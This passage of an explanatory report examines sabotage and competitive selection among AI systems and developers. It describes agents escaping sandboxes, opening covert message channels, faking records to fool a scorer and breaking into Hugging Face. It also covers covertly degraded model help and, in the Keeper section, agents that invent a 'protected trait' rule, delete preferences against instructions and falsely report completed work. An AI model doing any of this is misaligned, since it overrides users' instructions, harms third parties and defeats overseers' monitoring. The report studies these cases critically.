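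Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment failed to deter the models. Models chose a harmful meme 63 per cent of the time after the network had removed their previous post, and 35 per cent of the time after a round without a removal. However, models that post more harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they are overrepresented in the rounds that follow a removal. Measuring deterrence would require comparing the same model's behaviour with and without a penalty.

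### Role-play, confusion and real work

Even if these numbers are accurate, they may not show how AI agents would compete. The models may have been acting out a story about ruthless competitors, or they may not have understood the game.

There is a strong case that the models were role-playing. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the race prompt, with six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, but human players' own appetite for risk had hardly affected their play. A model's score in such a game therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, and a different wording could move the same model to the other end of the ranking.

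Another test by Pham and colleagues suggests that the model was confused about the rules. They replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and placed the same game in several stories. Changing the story changed the rate of Unsafe play by as much as 34 points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. A player who understood the rules would have no reason to care which letter stood for which move. The model also failed a comprehension check, correctly updating the state of the race only 12.5 per cent of the time.

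Confusion is a less convincing explanation for some other results. Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to risk, as one would expect from a model that understood at least the main trade-off. In *MemeEconomy*, the threatening prompt shifted the behavior of all ten models in the same direction. The effect persisted in the two models that Sakib and colleagues retested without requiring a fixed format for their reasoning.

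The role-play objection undermines claims that a model has a competitive personality, but it matters less when assessing the damage an agent could do. Companies also give working agents their goals through prompts, and an agent playing a ruthless competitor can do real damage if it has access to a rival's data. If one sentence about an alliance or a removal can change a model's conduct in a game, a careless sentence in a company's instructions might change an agent's conduct at work.

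The larger uncertainty is whether a model that chooses sabotage in a game would also sabotage a real competitor. In the conference game, the prompt says that reviewers may report the lower score, and sabotage takes a single reply. To ruin a competitor's training run, an agent would have to think of the idea, gain access, carry out many steps without being noticed and probably disobey its instructions. A model that picks sabotage from a list of options might do none of this. On the other hand, an agent working for weeks would have many more opportunities for sabotage than a reviewer in a ten-round game.

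A model's words do not reliably predict even its choices in a game. In *neuralFOMO*, GPT-5-mini gave the highest ratings on a questionnaire about envy and Llama-4-Maverick gave moderate ones, but Llama-4-Maverick was the destructive one in the points game.

The choice of models also limits the evidence. The clearest results on sabotage come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash, which are built for speed and low cost, and the models in *neuralFOMO* and the debates date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 5 is larger and newer, but it played a game in which sabotage was impossible. A more informative experiment would give capable agents real programming work and access to a competitor's files, and compare their conduct with and without a prize for finishing first. The models' weights would still stay fixed during the contest, whereas training would strengthen whatever behaviour had won.

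## How selecting AI systems by competition differs from a contest between people

Competitive selection means keeping, copying or strengthening the AI systems or behaviours that score best against others. Training that strengthens winning behaviour is one form of it, and can make a model act as if it were pursuing a prize even if it never wanted one.

### What a high score does to a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the attempts differ because its choices are partly random. A program scores each attempt, for instance with 1 if software passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training process compares each score with a baseline, roughly the score expected on that task. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in above-baseline attempts become more likely and those in below-baseline attempts less likely. The adjusted model makes the next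 set of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Small adjustments in training compound. If a trick appears in one attempt in 100 and each training cycle multiplies its odds by 1.1, it will appear in 54 per cent of attempts after 50 cycles. A person who cheats for a prize has to foresee the prize, but training strengthens a trick whether the model planned it or hit on it by accident.

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in an interview quoted by Hindustan Times that when a model succeeds, "the path that they took gets reinforced". If the scoring program checks only the result, training reinforces a successful path whether or not it involved cheating. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a 2026 security incident. During training, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the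 original and copied it, and the reward reinforced this behaviour.

### Scoring attempts against each other

The baseline has to come from somewhere. One method trains a second model, called a critic, to predict scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic and uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. DeepSeek later used this kind of training at larger scale for its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, gives the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

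advantage = (score − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Attempts that score above the mean get a positive advantage, and those below it get a negative one.

When a training method compares each attempt with the others in its group, only relative performance counts, as in a tournament, although several attempts can come out ahead. Contest theorists recommend a fixed standard to prevent sabotage, because nobody gains when a rival misses it. A test with a pass mark can be such a standard, but it becomes a contest again if the training method then compares the attempts with each other.

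Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1.00. Now suppose one of the successful attempts makes the other fail, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The numbers in the table are calculated from the formula and do not come from a real training run.

| Attempt | Advantage without sabotage | Advantage with sabotage |
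|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Victim | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Each of the two failures | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The saboteur did no better on its own task, but training now encourages everything it did, including the sabotage, 73 per cent more strongly. With a fixed baseline of 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, its advantage would be 0.5 with or without sabotage. In general, subtracting a baseline doesn't favour any behaviour as long as an attempt can't influence the baseline, but the saboteur's attempt did.

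*OR Else* notes that conventions for the standard deviation vary. The table divides by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less than that number gives 0.87 and 1.50 for the saboteur, which is the same proportional gain.

A saboteur gains much less in a large group. When scores are 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on q, the share of attempts that succeeded, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains. A successful attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). In a group of 64 with 32 successes, spoiling one of them raises the saboteur's advantage only from 1.00 to 1.03, and the other 30 successes gain just as much. The same dilution protects contestants in a large contest between people.

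The formula also discourages helping another attempt at the same task. If a successful attempt helps one of the two failed attempts succeed, the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the helper's advantage drops from 1.00 to 0.58. Helping an attempt at a different task doesn't lower the helper's advantage, because that attempt belongs to another group, so two attempts at different tasks could both gain by swapping answers.

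Competition can select for sabotage only if one AI system's attempt at a task can affect another attempt. Developers try to prevent this by running each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Training also can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs, so a system would first have to reach another attempt and damage it at least once.

### When isolation failed

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated reached one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit particular software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to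 measure the agents' full ability.

About 1,200 of these agents found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

The trouble began with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for ways to pass anyway and soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They then tried to find out how the program worked and how to fool it.

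Wijk and colleagues conclude that this interest in the scorer was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. But 89 also expressed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and an AI model classified the agents with little human checking. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass.

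The agents mostly cooperated. Some with the same task formed teams, and one that was running out of time passed its notes to a duplicate with a larger budget. Others risked their own tasks to test ideas for the group. The conflicts that Wijk and colleagues describe concerned shared tools, such as one agent overwriting another's files, and some were accidental. Coordinating agents also pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The coordinators did this to get information for the group and gained nothing from the failures themselves.

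This does not refute the worked example. ExploitGym was a test, so its scores did not change the agents' weights during it. As far as the agents could tell, each had to meet a fixed standard, and contest theory doesn't predict sabotage in that situation either. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents. In describing that training, OpenAI says rewards came from completing tasks and does not mention rewards for beating other attempts. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

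The incident is better evidence of another danger, that a developer's agents could attack a competitor even though neither they nor the developer's managers meant to slow it down. The agents attacked Hugging Face because doing so might help them score. It was not their rival, and no one had offered them a reward for damaging it. An attack like this on a competitor would not be sabotage by the definition used for people and companies, but the victim might have trouble telling it from sabotage.

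### Rewards and copies

An employer who pays a bonus rewards a person, who then decides what to do next, whereas training rewards the conduct directly. OpenAI's review of its records supports this distinction. In one case, an agent had to set a time on a social media post but had no button to do it. The agent took control of more of the computer than it was supposed to, changed the time and received a positive reward. This sort of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

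The record doesn't isolate the cause, because the model was also becoming more capable. A fault that appears during training also doesn't always become more common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own training runs for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found examples, but they did not become more frequent over training.

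Contestants in a human tournament are also different people, whereas attempts in a training group usually come from the same model, so the next adjustment to the weights applies to both saboteur and victim. In the worked example, the advantages add up to zero with or without sabotage. Sabotage therefore shifts encouragement from the victim to the saboteur, and training makes the model less likely to repeat whatever the victim had done right. Although a person can gain by ruining a colleague's work, a developer gets a worse model when its attempts ruin each other.

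Shared weights might also make agents more willing to cooperate. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal research model, and some referred to the others as peers or a collective. But the other 5 per cent, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The analysis of 100 agents that joined found a wish to help others in only 21. The agents also had a common interest in fooling the scorer, and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, so the incident can't show how much shared weights contributed to the cooperation.

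### Penalties and norms

A fine deters a person who expects to pay it. A penalty can affect a model either because the developer includes it in the training score or because the model accounts for a possible penalty when choosing its actions. Fining the company afterwards doesn't affect the model unless the company responds by changing the model's training or instructions.

A training penalty also applies only to cheating that the developer detects. Suppose a successful cheat scores 1 if unnoticed and −1 if caught. The developer catches open cheating 90 per cent of the time and hidden cheating 10 per cent of the time, so open cheating scores −0.8 on average and hidden cheating 0.8. If honest attempts average 0.5, training will discourage open cheating but favour hidden cheating over honest work, even if the model doesn't plan any deception.

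The Hugging Face incident provides evidence of how AI agents respond to penalties they expect. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the agents' records, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had worked out. But many agents expected such a check and put effort into making their answers look legitimate. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained successful, mostly trivial, trials of faked entries. Expecting a check made simple cheating less attractive to the agents, but it also gave them a reason to hide what they were doing. OpenAI now plans to add reward models that detect and discourage misconduct during training. Whether these models reduce misconduct or only make it harder to see will depend largely on how much of it they miss.

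Norms also restrain people. In the envelope experiment, students could under-report a rival's work without losing anything, but few reported zero. Models can state similar norms. Many agents in the July incident wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task or might be unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

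However, the agents followed some norms towards each other. They asked for holds on shared tools, respected many of those holds, and apologised for false alarms. So the problem may have been whose interests the norms protected, more than a lack of norms.

A developer can change a model's restraint far more quickly than an employer can change the character of a workforce. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software from one of its commercial products could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI designed this test itself, after the incident. The result is consistent with the experiments in which a description of a cautious or reckless executive greatly changed how a model played. A careless developer could presumably remove restraint just as easily.

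### Many more attempts, and a record of them

People in laboratory contests get much less practice than AI models do in training. The groups in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment played 30 rounds. *Hindustan Times* reports that AI companies train models on tens of thousands of graded tasks, possibly hundreds of thousands, and that a model attempts each one hundreds of times. A move with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring on each attempt would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in 30 rounds. In a million attempts, it would appear about 100 times, and training could then make it common.

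At OpenAI on 8 May, before the July incident, an agent in training could not complete a task because it had no internet access. While trying to get around the restriction, it happened to leave a file on a shared service. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of such improvised channels, probably because it had also taught the models to collaborate through official ones. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

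Unlike organisers of a human contest, developers can record every step an agent takes, restart it from any point and change one fact to see what it does. Anthropic used this method after finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

One of these models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck rather than a reliable scruple. There would be no way to check this for a human saboteur who had a change of heart, because a person's decision can't be rerun. The four incidents also show that agents can break rules without coordinating or hiding what they did, since each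 involved a single agent working alone and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

Recording conduct is only useful if someone reviews the records in time. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the incidents. It later scanned roughly 481 million and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. At OpenAI, agents left each other messages for two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that the company was unaware of the misbehaviour for most of that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's report confirms that a monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

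Outsiders have less of this power. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the relevant message-board activity up to 13 July, far more than an investigator of human misconduct could usually expect. But they could not run the main model. They also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

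### Selection by leaderboards and markets

Competitive selection continues after training. A developer may train several versions of a model and release the one with the highest test score. Suppose there are 20 versions, each with an even chance of solving each of 1,000 test tasks honestly. One of them also cheats successfully on a twentieth of the tasks it can't solve, which adds about 25 points to its expected score of 500. Scores typically vary by about 16 points through chance, so the cheating version has about a 41 per cent chance of coming first, compared with 5 per cent if it had been honest. The developer would probably not notice the cheating and would think it had picked the best model.

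Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, create similar pressure between companies. Customers and investors notice the winner, and competitors may copy its methods or train their own models on its outputs.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, including AI, and that a selfish species usually does better than one that makes sacrifices for other species. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future if these agents become more intelligent than people.

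*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI seems to meet these conditions, at least loosely, because models differ, developers reuse data and methods from one model in the next, and some models reach far more users than others.

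They establish that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also uses "selfish" broadly. It counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. An AI could do that while being entirely cooperative, so the argument, even if correct, doesn't imply that successful models will sabotage rivals. Markets would favour sabotage only if a model could interfere with its competitors, for example by scoring their answers on a leaderboard, and buyers didn't notice.

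In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that AI development is closer to the domestication of animals than to evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to keep, and they may choose docile ones. Dogs also satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but breeding has made them less dangerous to people than wolves. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems began reproducing and competing without human supervision.

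OpenAI's response to the July incident fits the comparison with breeding. It shut down the family of research models responsible, locked away their weights and stopped training models derived from them. But breeders can select only on traits they notice, and OpenAI acted after the break-in. Market selection is also slower than training. A company releases a few models a year, whereas a single training run may involve millions of attempts, so an undesirable trait is more likely to develop during training than through competition between products. The market may mainly influence what companies decide to train for.

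Persistence is an example of a useful trait that can lead agents to misbehave, even if nobody selects for selfishness. OpenAI describes it as crucial for complex work, and customers have reason to prefer an agent that doesn't give up. But OpenAI also found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. A company that trained its agents to give up sooner might have fewer break-ins, but its agents would also complete fewer hard tasks, and it could lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

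## Recorded and alleged cases among AI developers

The clearest accusation of sabotage in AI development is that an intern sabotaged his own employer. Most of the others accuse companies of weakening a product, copying a rival's model or selling software that failed. None of them is a proven case of one AI company damaging another's training run. OpenAI's agents attacked another company when they broke into Hugging Face, but this was not an attempt to slow a rival.

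### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024, but the case became widely known only in October. By then, Chinese social media users were saying that a trainee had planted malicious code in the company's training system and sat through meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless". Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* that ByteDance confirmed he had interfered with training tasks but denied that this had affected its large models or commercial projects.

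In November 2024, ByteDance sued a former intern surnamed Tian. According to TechNode, the company accuses him of tampering with a research project's code in June and July 2024, and wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Tian has repeatedly denied the accusation. A company insider told Yicai Global that Tian blamed another intern and complained to the police about defamation. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that a Beijing court accepted the case. These reports date from late 2024 and give no outcome, so they establish that ByteDance dismissed and sued Tian, but not that he was guilty.

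According to the rumours, the interference involved more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of up to tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". Legal experts cited by TechNode thought that the 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. The loss depends on how long the interference lasted as well as on the number of chips. If an hour on one chip costs $2, $1.1 million pays for 8,000 chips for just under three days, or 400 chips for about eight weeks. ByteDance also had reason to understate the damage to customers and investors, and to overstate it in court.

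In an internal notice, ByteDance attributed the tampering to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. Tampering to free chips for Tian's own work would be sabotage in the economists' sense, but tampering out of anger alone would not. It is unclear from the reports whether his work would have benefited, so even a court ruling against him would be weak evidence that competition caused the damage.

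In December 2024, a month after ByteDance sued Tian, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave an award to an image-generation paper with him as first author. His former department at ByteDance produced the paper with Peking University. Contest theorists recommend taking the prize away from a saboteur, but in research the employer who makes the accusation often doesn't control the prize. The award has no bearing on whether Tian tampered with anything.

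### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The most serious accusation against a company concerned Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, released on 9 June 2026. In the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples of such work were building the systems that prepare and run pre-training, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

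Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces it in full. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read software blog, also quoted it at the time.

Under the limits, Fable would answer requests about frontier AI development less well, without telling the user. Anthropic listed several ways to do this, including changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and giving the model a small amount of extra training. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Under its other safeguards, Fable passed risky requests in cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The launch announcement described those safeguards but not the limits on AI development.

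Anthropic limited this help for safety reasons, and it kept that explanation in its revised *System Card* (2026). It feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the terms.

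This explains why Anthropic limited the help, but not why it hid the limits. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that secrecy may have made the limits harder to defeat. Someone trying to get past a filter can keep changing a request until the warning disappears. If the answer only gets a little worse, it is much harder to tell which attempts worked. The essay also raises the objection that the same argument would apply to cyber-attacks, where Anthropic used visible safeguards.

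Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. Some of the critics were safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. They had practical reasons to worry because much safety research involves training models, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell which requests would trigger the limits.

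Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, keeping the restriction but making it visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". In the web interface and apps, Opus now handles the restricted requests and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic warned that the new version might block more harmless requests at first.

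Whether the original policy was sabotage depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an engineer at a rival company could finish a job in 10 days with Fable's full help, 14 days with another company's model, and 18 days with a secretly weakened Fable. If Fable openly refuses, she switches to the other model and loses four days. If it secretly gives her worse answers, she may keep using it and lose eight. Refusing to help a competitor only withholds a service, but the additional four days are damage caused by the concealment.

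Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. The company said it wanted to avoid a dangerous acceleration, and that may well be true. But the policy also suited its commercial interests, and it's impossible to tell from the policy alone which motive mattered more. Howard's objection has some force, because a company worried only about the speed of AI development would have reason to restrict its own research too. Anthropic could reply that the danger lies in developers with weaker safeguards, but it would then be judging competitors it was trying to beat.

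The limits also applied to every customer who triggered them, so Anthropic would not have had to share the benefit with other rivals, as someone who attacks a single rival does. But the limits would probably have done little to its strongest rivals, because OpenAI and Google have capable models of their own. Smaller companies, universities and developers of open models would have lost more. Nobody has published a measurement of how much work the limits slowed in the short time they were active.

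In the same system card, Anthropic listed undermining research at other large AI developers as one way its model could cause harm if it were misaligned. It rated the overall risk from such misbehaviour as very low. To a customer, a model that secretly underperforms on its developer's instructions would look much like one that does so because it is misaligned.

### The claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, some users claimed that Claude was still sabotaging machine-learning work. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The two versions share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions.

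Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the complaints in detail. A pixel artist who uses the name Astropulse compared an image model he had built with Claude's help to one he had built with help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the second produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed his training runs and left out most of the high-resolution examples.

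The contrast comes from one project with each assistant, so Neon may simply have been better at the job, or luckier. A fairer test would give each assistant the same specification many times, and compare its mistakes on AI research with its mistakes on equally difficult work of other kinds. If Claude were protecting Anthropic from competition, it should do unusually badly on the AI research. The news reports don't describe any such test among the accusers' evidence.

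The other complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged its code, and Neon reported that Claude had made the software ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline that an engineer had pulled from work logs and messages and Neon had summarised.

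According to the timeline, Keeper's staff told Claude in October to test all the preferences about looks and to keep each one unless it made the results less accurate. Claude agreed. But within about an hour and a half, its helper agents had excluded ethnicity as a "protected trait" and then excluded skin tone too. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. One of its agents then advised leaving the decision to a human, but another deleted the preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message assuring a manager that every preference was included.

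Keeper says that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Nearly a quarter of them also lost preferences that had nothing to do with skin tone. One member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well.

If the timeline is accurate, Claude's agents disobeyed a clear instruction and Claude gave its users false assurances. But Keeper, a matchmaking company, doesn't compete with Anthropic, so a plan to hold back rivals would not explain what happened. The code also removed preferences about freckles, which Keeper's model didn't track, so at least part of the rule had a technical explanation. The timeline suggests that later agents treated one agent's label as a rule without checking who had made it. On 20 November, another agent applied the rule to a new task.

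Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied the accusations, saying that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. According to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, he also said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research, apart from the mistake in Fable 5's first two days. He attributed some of the problems to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and follows them too strictly. Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in Opus 5.5, a model without the latest training changes.

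Overcaution is a fairly good explanation for the deleted preferences at Keeper, but not for Claude telling a manager that they were still there. False assurances are a known fault, however, and Claude has given them when it had no rival to hold back. In the June system card, Anthropic described cases from its own work in which Claude claimed to have tested something end to end when it hadn't, and reported a software release as healthy without checking properly.

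The latest model does sometimes leave work unfinished. The Russian report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In tests on open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1.

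An open-ended research question gives a model many more opportunities to stop early than a programming task with a clear goal does. This may help explain the gap between 13 and 63 per cent, which a user who moved from ordinary programming to AI research might see as deliberate obstruction. Follow-up tests also found that changing the instructions and supporting software could reduce early stopping. That fits poor judgement about when to stop better than a fixed policy of obstruction, although instructions can change a deliberate policy too.

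Anthropic admits that it used training to limit some of the new model's skills that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. It says the changes should not interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, which is set at a doubling of its pace of AI progress. If so, the motive would have been to avoid triggering that policy, whatever the effect on rivals.

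A publicly disclosed limit of this kind doesn't deceive customers the way Fable 5's original limits did, because customers who know about it can choose another model. Anthropic still has an advantage if it keeps a stronger version for itself. A user who finds Claude surprisingly bad at one part of AI research may also be unable to tell whether the cause is a trained limit or an ordinary mistake.

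### Copying a rival's model, and cutting off its access

Disputes over copying involve taking a rival's work rather than sabotaging it. In March 2026, the OECD's database of AI incidents recorded Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) gives a short AI-generated summary of the accusation, which is evidence that Anthropic made it but not that it was true. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning about illicit distillation when it released Fable 5.2.

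The same company can be on either side of such disputes. Rogelberg reports a claim that ByteDance used OpenAI's technology to develop its chatbot, Doubao. ByteDance replied that it had a licence to use ChatGPT's programming interface, had used it to label data early in development, and had later removed that material.

Trade-secret claims similarly allege that a competitor or departing employee took confidential information. A company can also expose its own secrets. The OECD entry records that Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

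Developers can respond to suspected copying by cutting off a competitor's access to their models. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, a Greek article based on Wired and TechCrunch, says that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's programming tools before GPT-5's release. It still allowed access for evaluation and safety work. OpenAI said that comparing its models with competitors' was standard industry practice, and complained that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

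The cut-off may have slowed some of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI knew about it and could use other tools. Fable 5's safeguard against distillation was also visible. A developer that instead fed subtly wrong answers to suspected copiers would damage any model they trained on those answers. This would be sabotage even if the developer did it to defend itself against theft, and it would do the same damage to a customer wrongly suspected of copying.

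### Why public cases are a poor guide

Two earlier complaints about Claude show how easily people can mistake bugs for deliberate acts. In August and September 2025, many users noticed that its answers were getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately restricting it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic found three technical faults, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers, and that the company's own checks had not caught them promptly. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks about Claude Code. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame, but later admitted to a series of engineering mistakes.

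In both cases, the users were right that quality had fallen. The evidence that nobody intended it is mainly Anthropic's own account, but ordinary software faults are so common that they are usually the more likely explanation. If, for example, bugs ruined 100 out of every 1,000 machine-learning projects and sabotage ruined one, a developer who knew only that their project had failed would put the chance of sabotage at about 1 per cent.

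A confession from the model may not change that figure. Drew Breunig, the founder of the software company Cmpnd, pointed out during the November dispute that models almost always apologise after a failed session, even when they made the right decision. If a model apologises equally often after bugs and after sabotage, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* reports that one of the accusers, the start-up founder Pietro Schirano, complained that Claude admitted to errors without explaining them. Such an admission is at most evidence of an error. Kozloski's question to Neon had a similar weakness, because it asked specifically about sabotage. It would have been a better test to ask for an explanation of the fault without suggesting a culprit.

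Successful sabotage may never become public. The uproar over Fable 5 started because a paragraph in the system card disclosed the limits, not because users had noticed worse answers. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, the limits might have lasted much longer. The later version notifies users when it sends their request to a weaker model. One user who got this notice wrote that the work was good and that he would not have known about the switch otherwise.

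Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting they were sabotaged means admitting their security was weak. ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal two months after it happened, when rumours were already circulating. If victims notice one case in five and publicise one in four of those, a single public case would be consistent with about 20 real ones. Nobody knows either fraction, so we can't conclude from the small number of public cases that sabotage is rare. The public cases are probably the clumsier ones, and insiders may be easier to catch because their employer has the records.

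Many accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms it accuses of copying. Nathan Lambert, who criticised the Fable limits, works on open models that are an alternative to Anthropic's. In the Keeper case, a model made by one of Anthropic's competitors carried out the audit and summarised the evidence. The accusations may still be true, and the criticism of Fable 5 was based on Anthropic's own words. But because of these interests, an accusation needs support from records that others can examine.

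A company accused of sabotage often has the best records of what happened. Users have their own logs and code, but only Anthropic can see which safeguards acted on a request or how it trained the model. Arbus invited people with unfinished tasks to send in their session identifiers so that the company could investigate. That may well be the quickest way to find a bug, but a user who suspects sabotage would have to rely on the accused company's own investigation.

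## Sabotage between states as a deterrent

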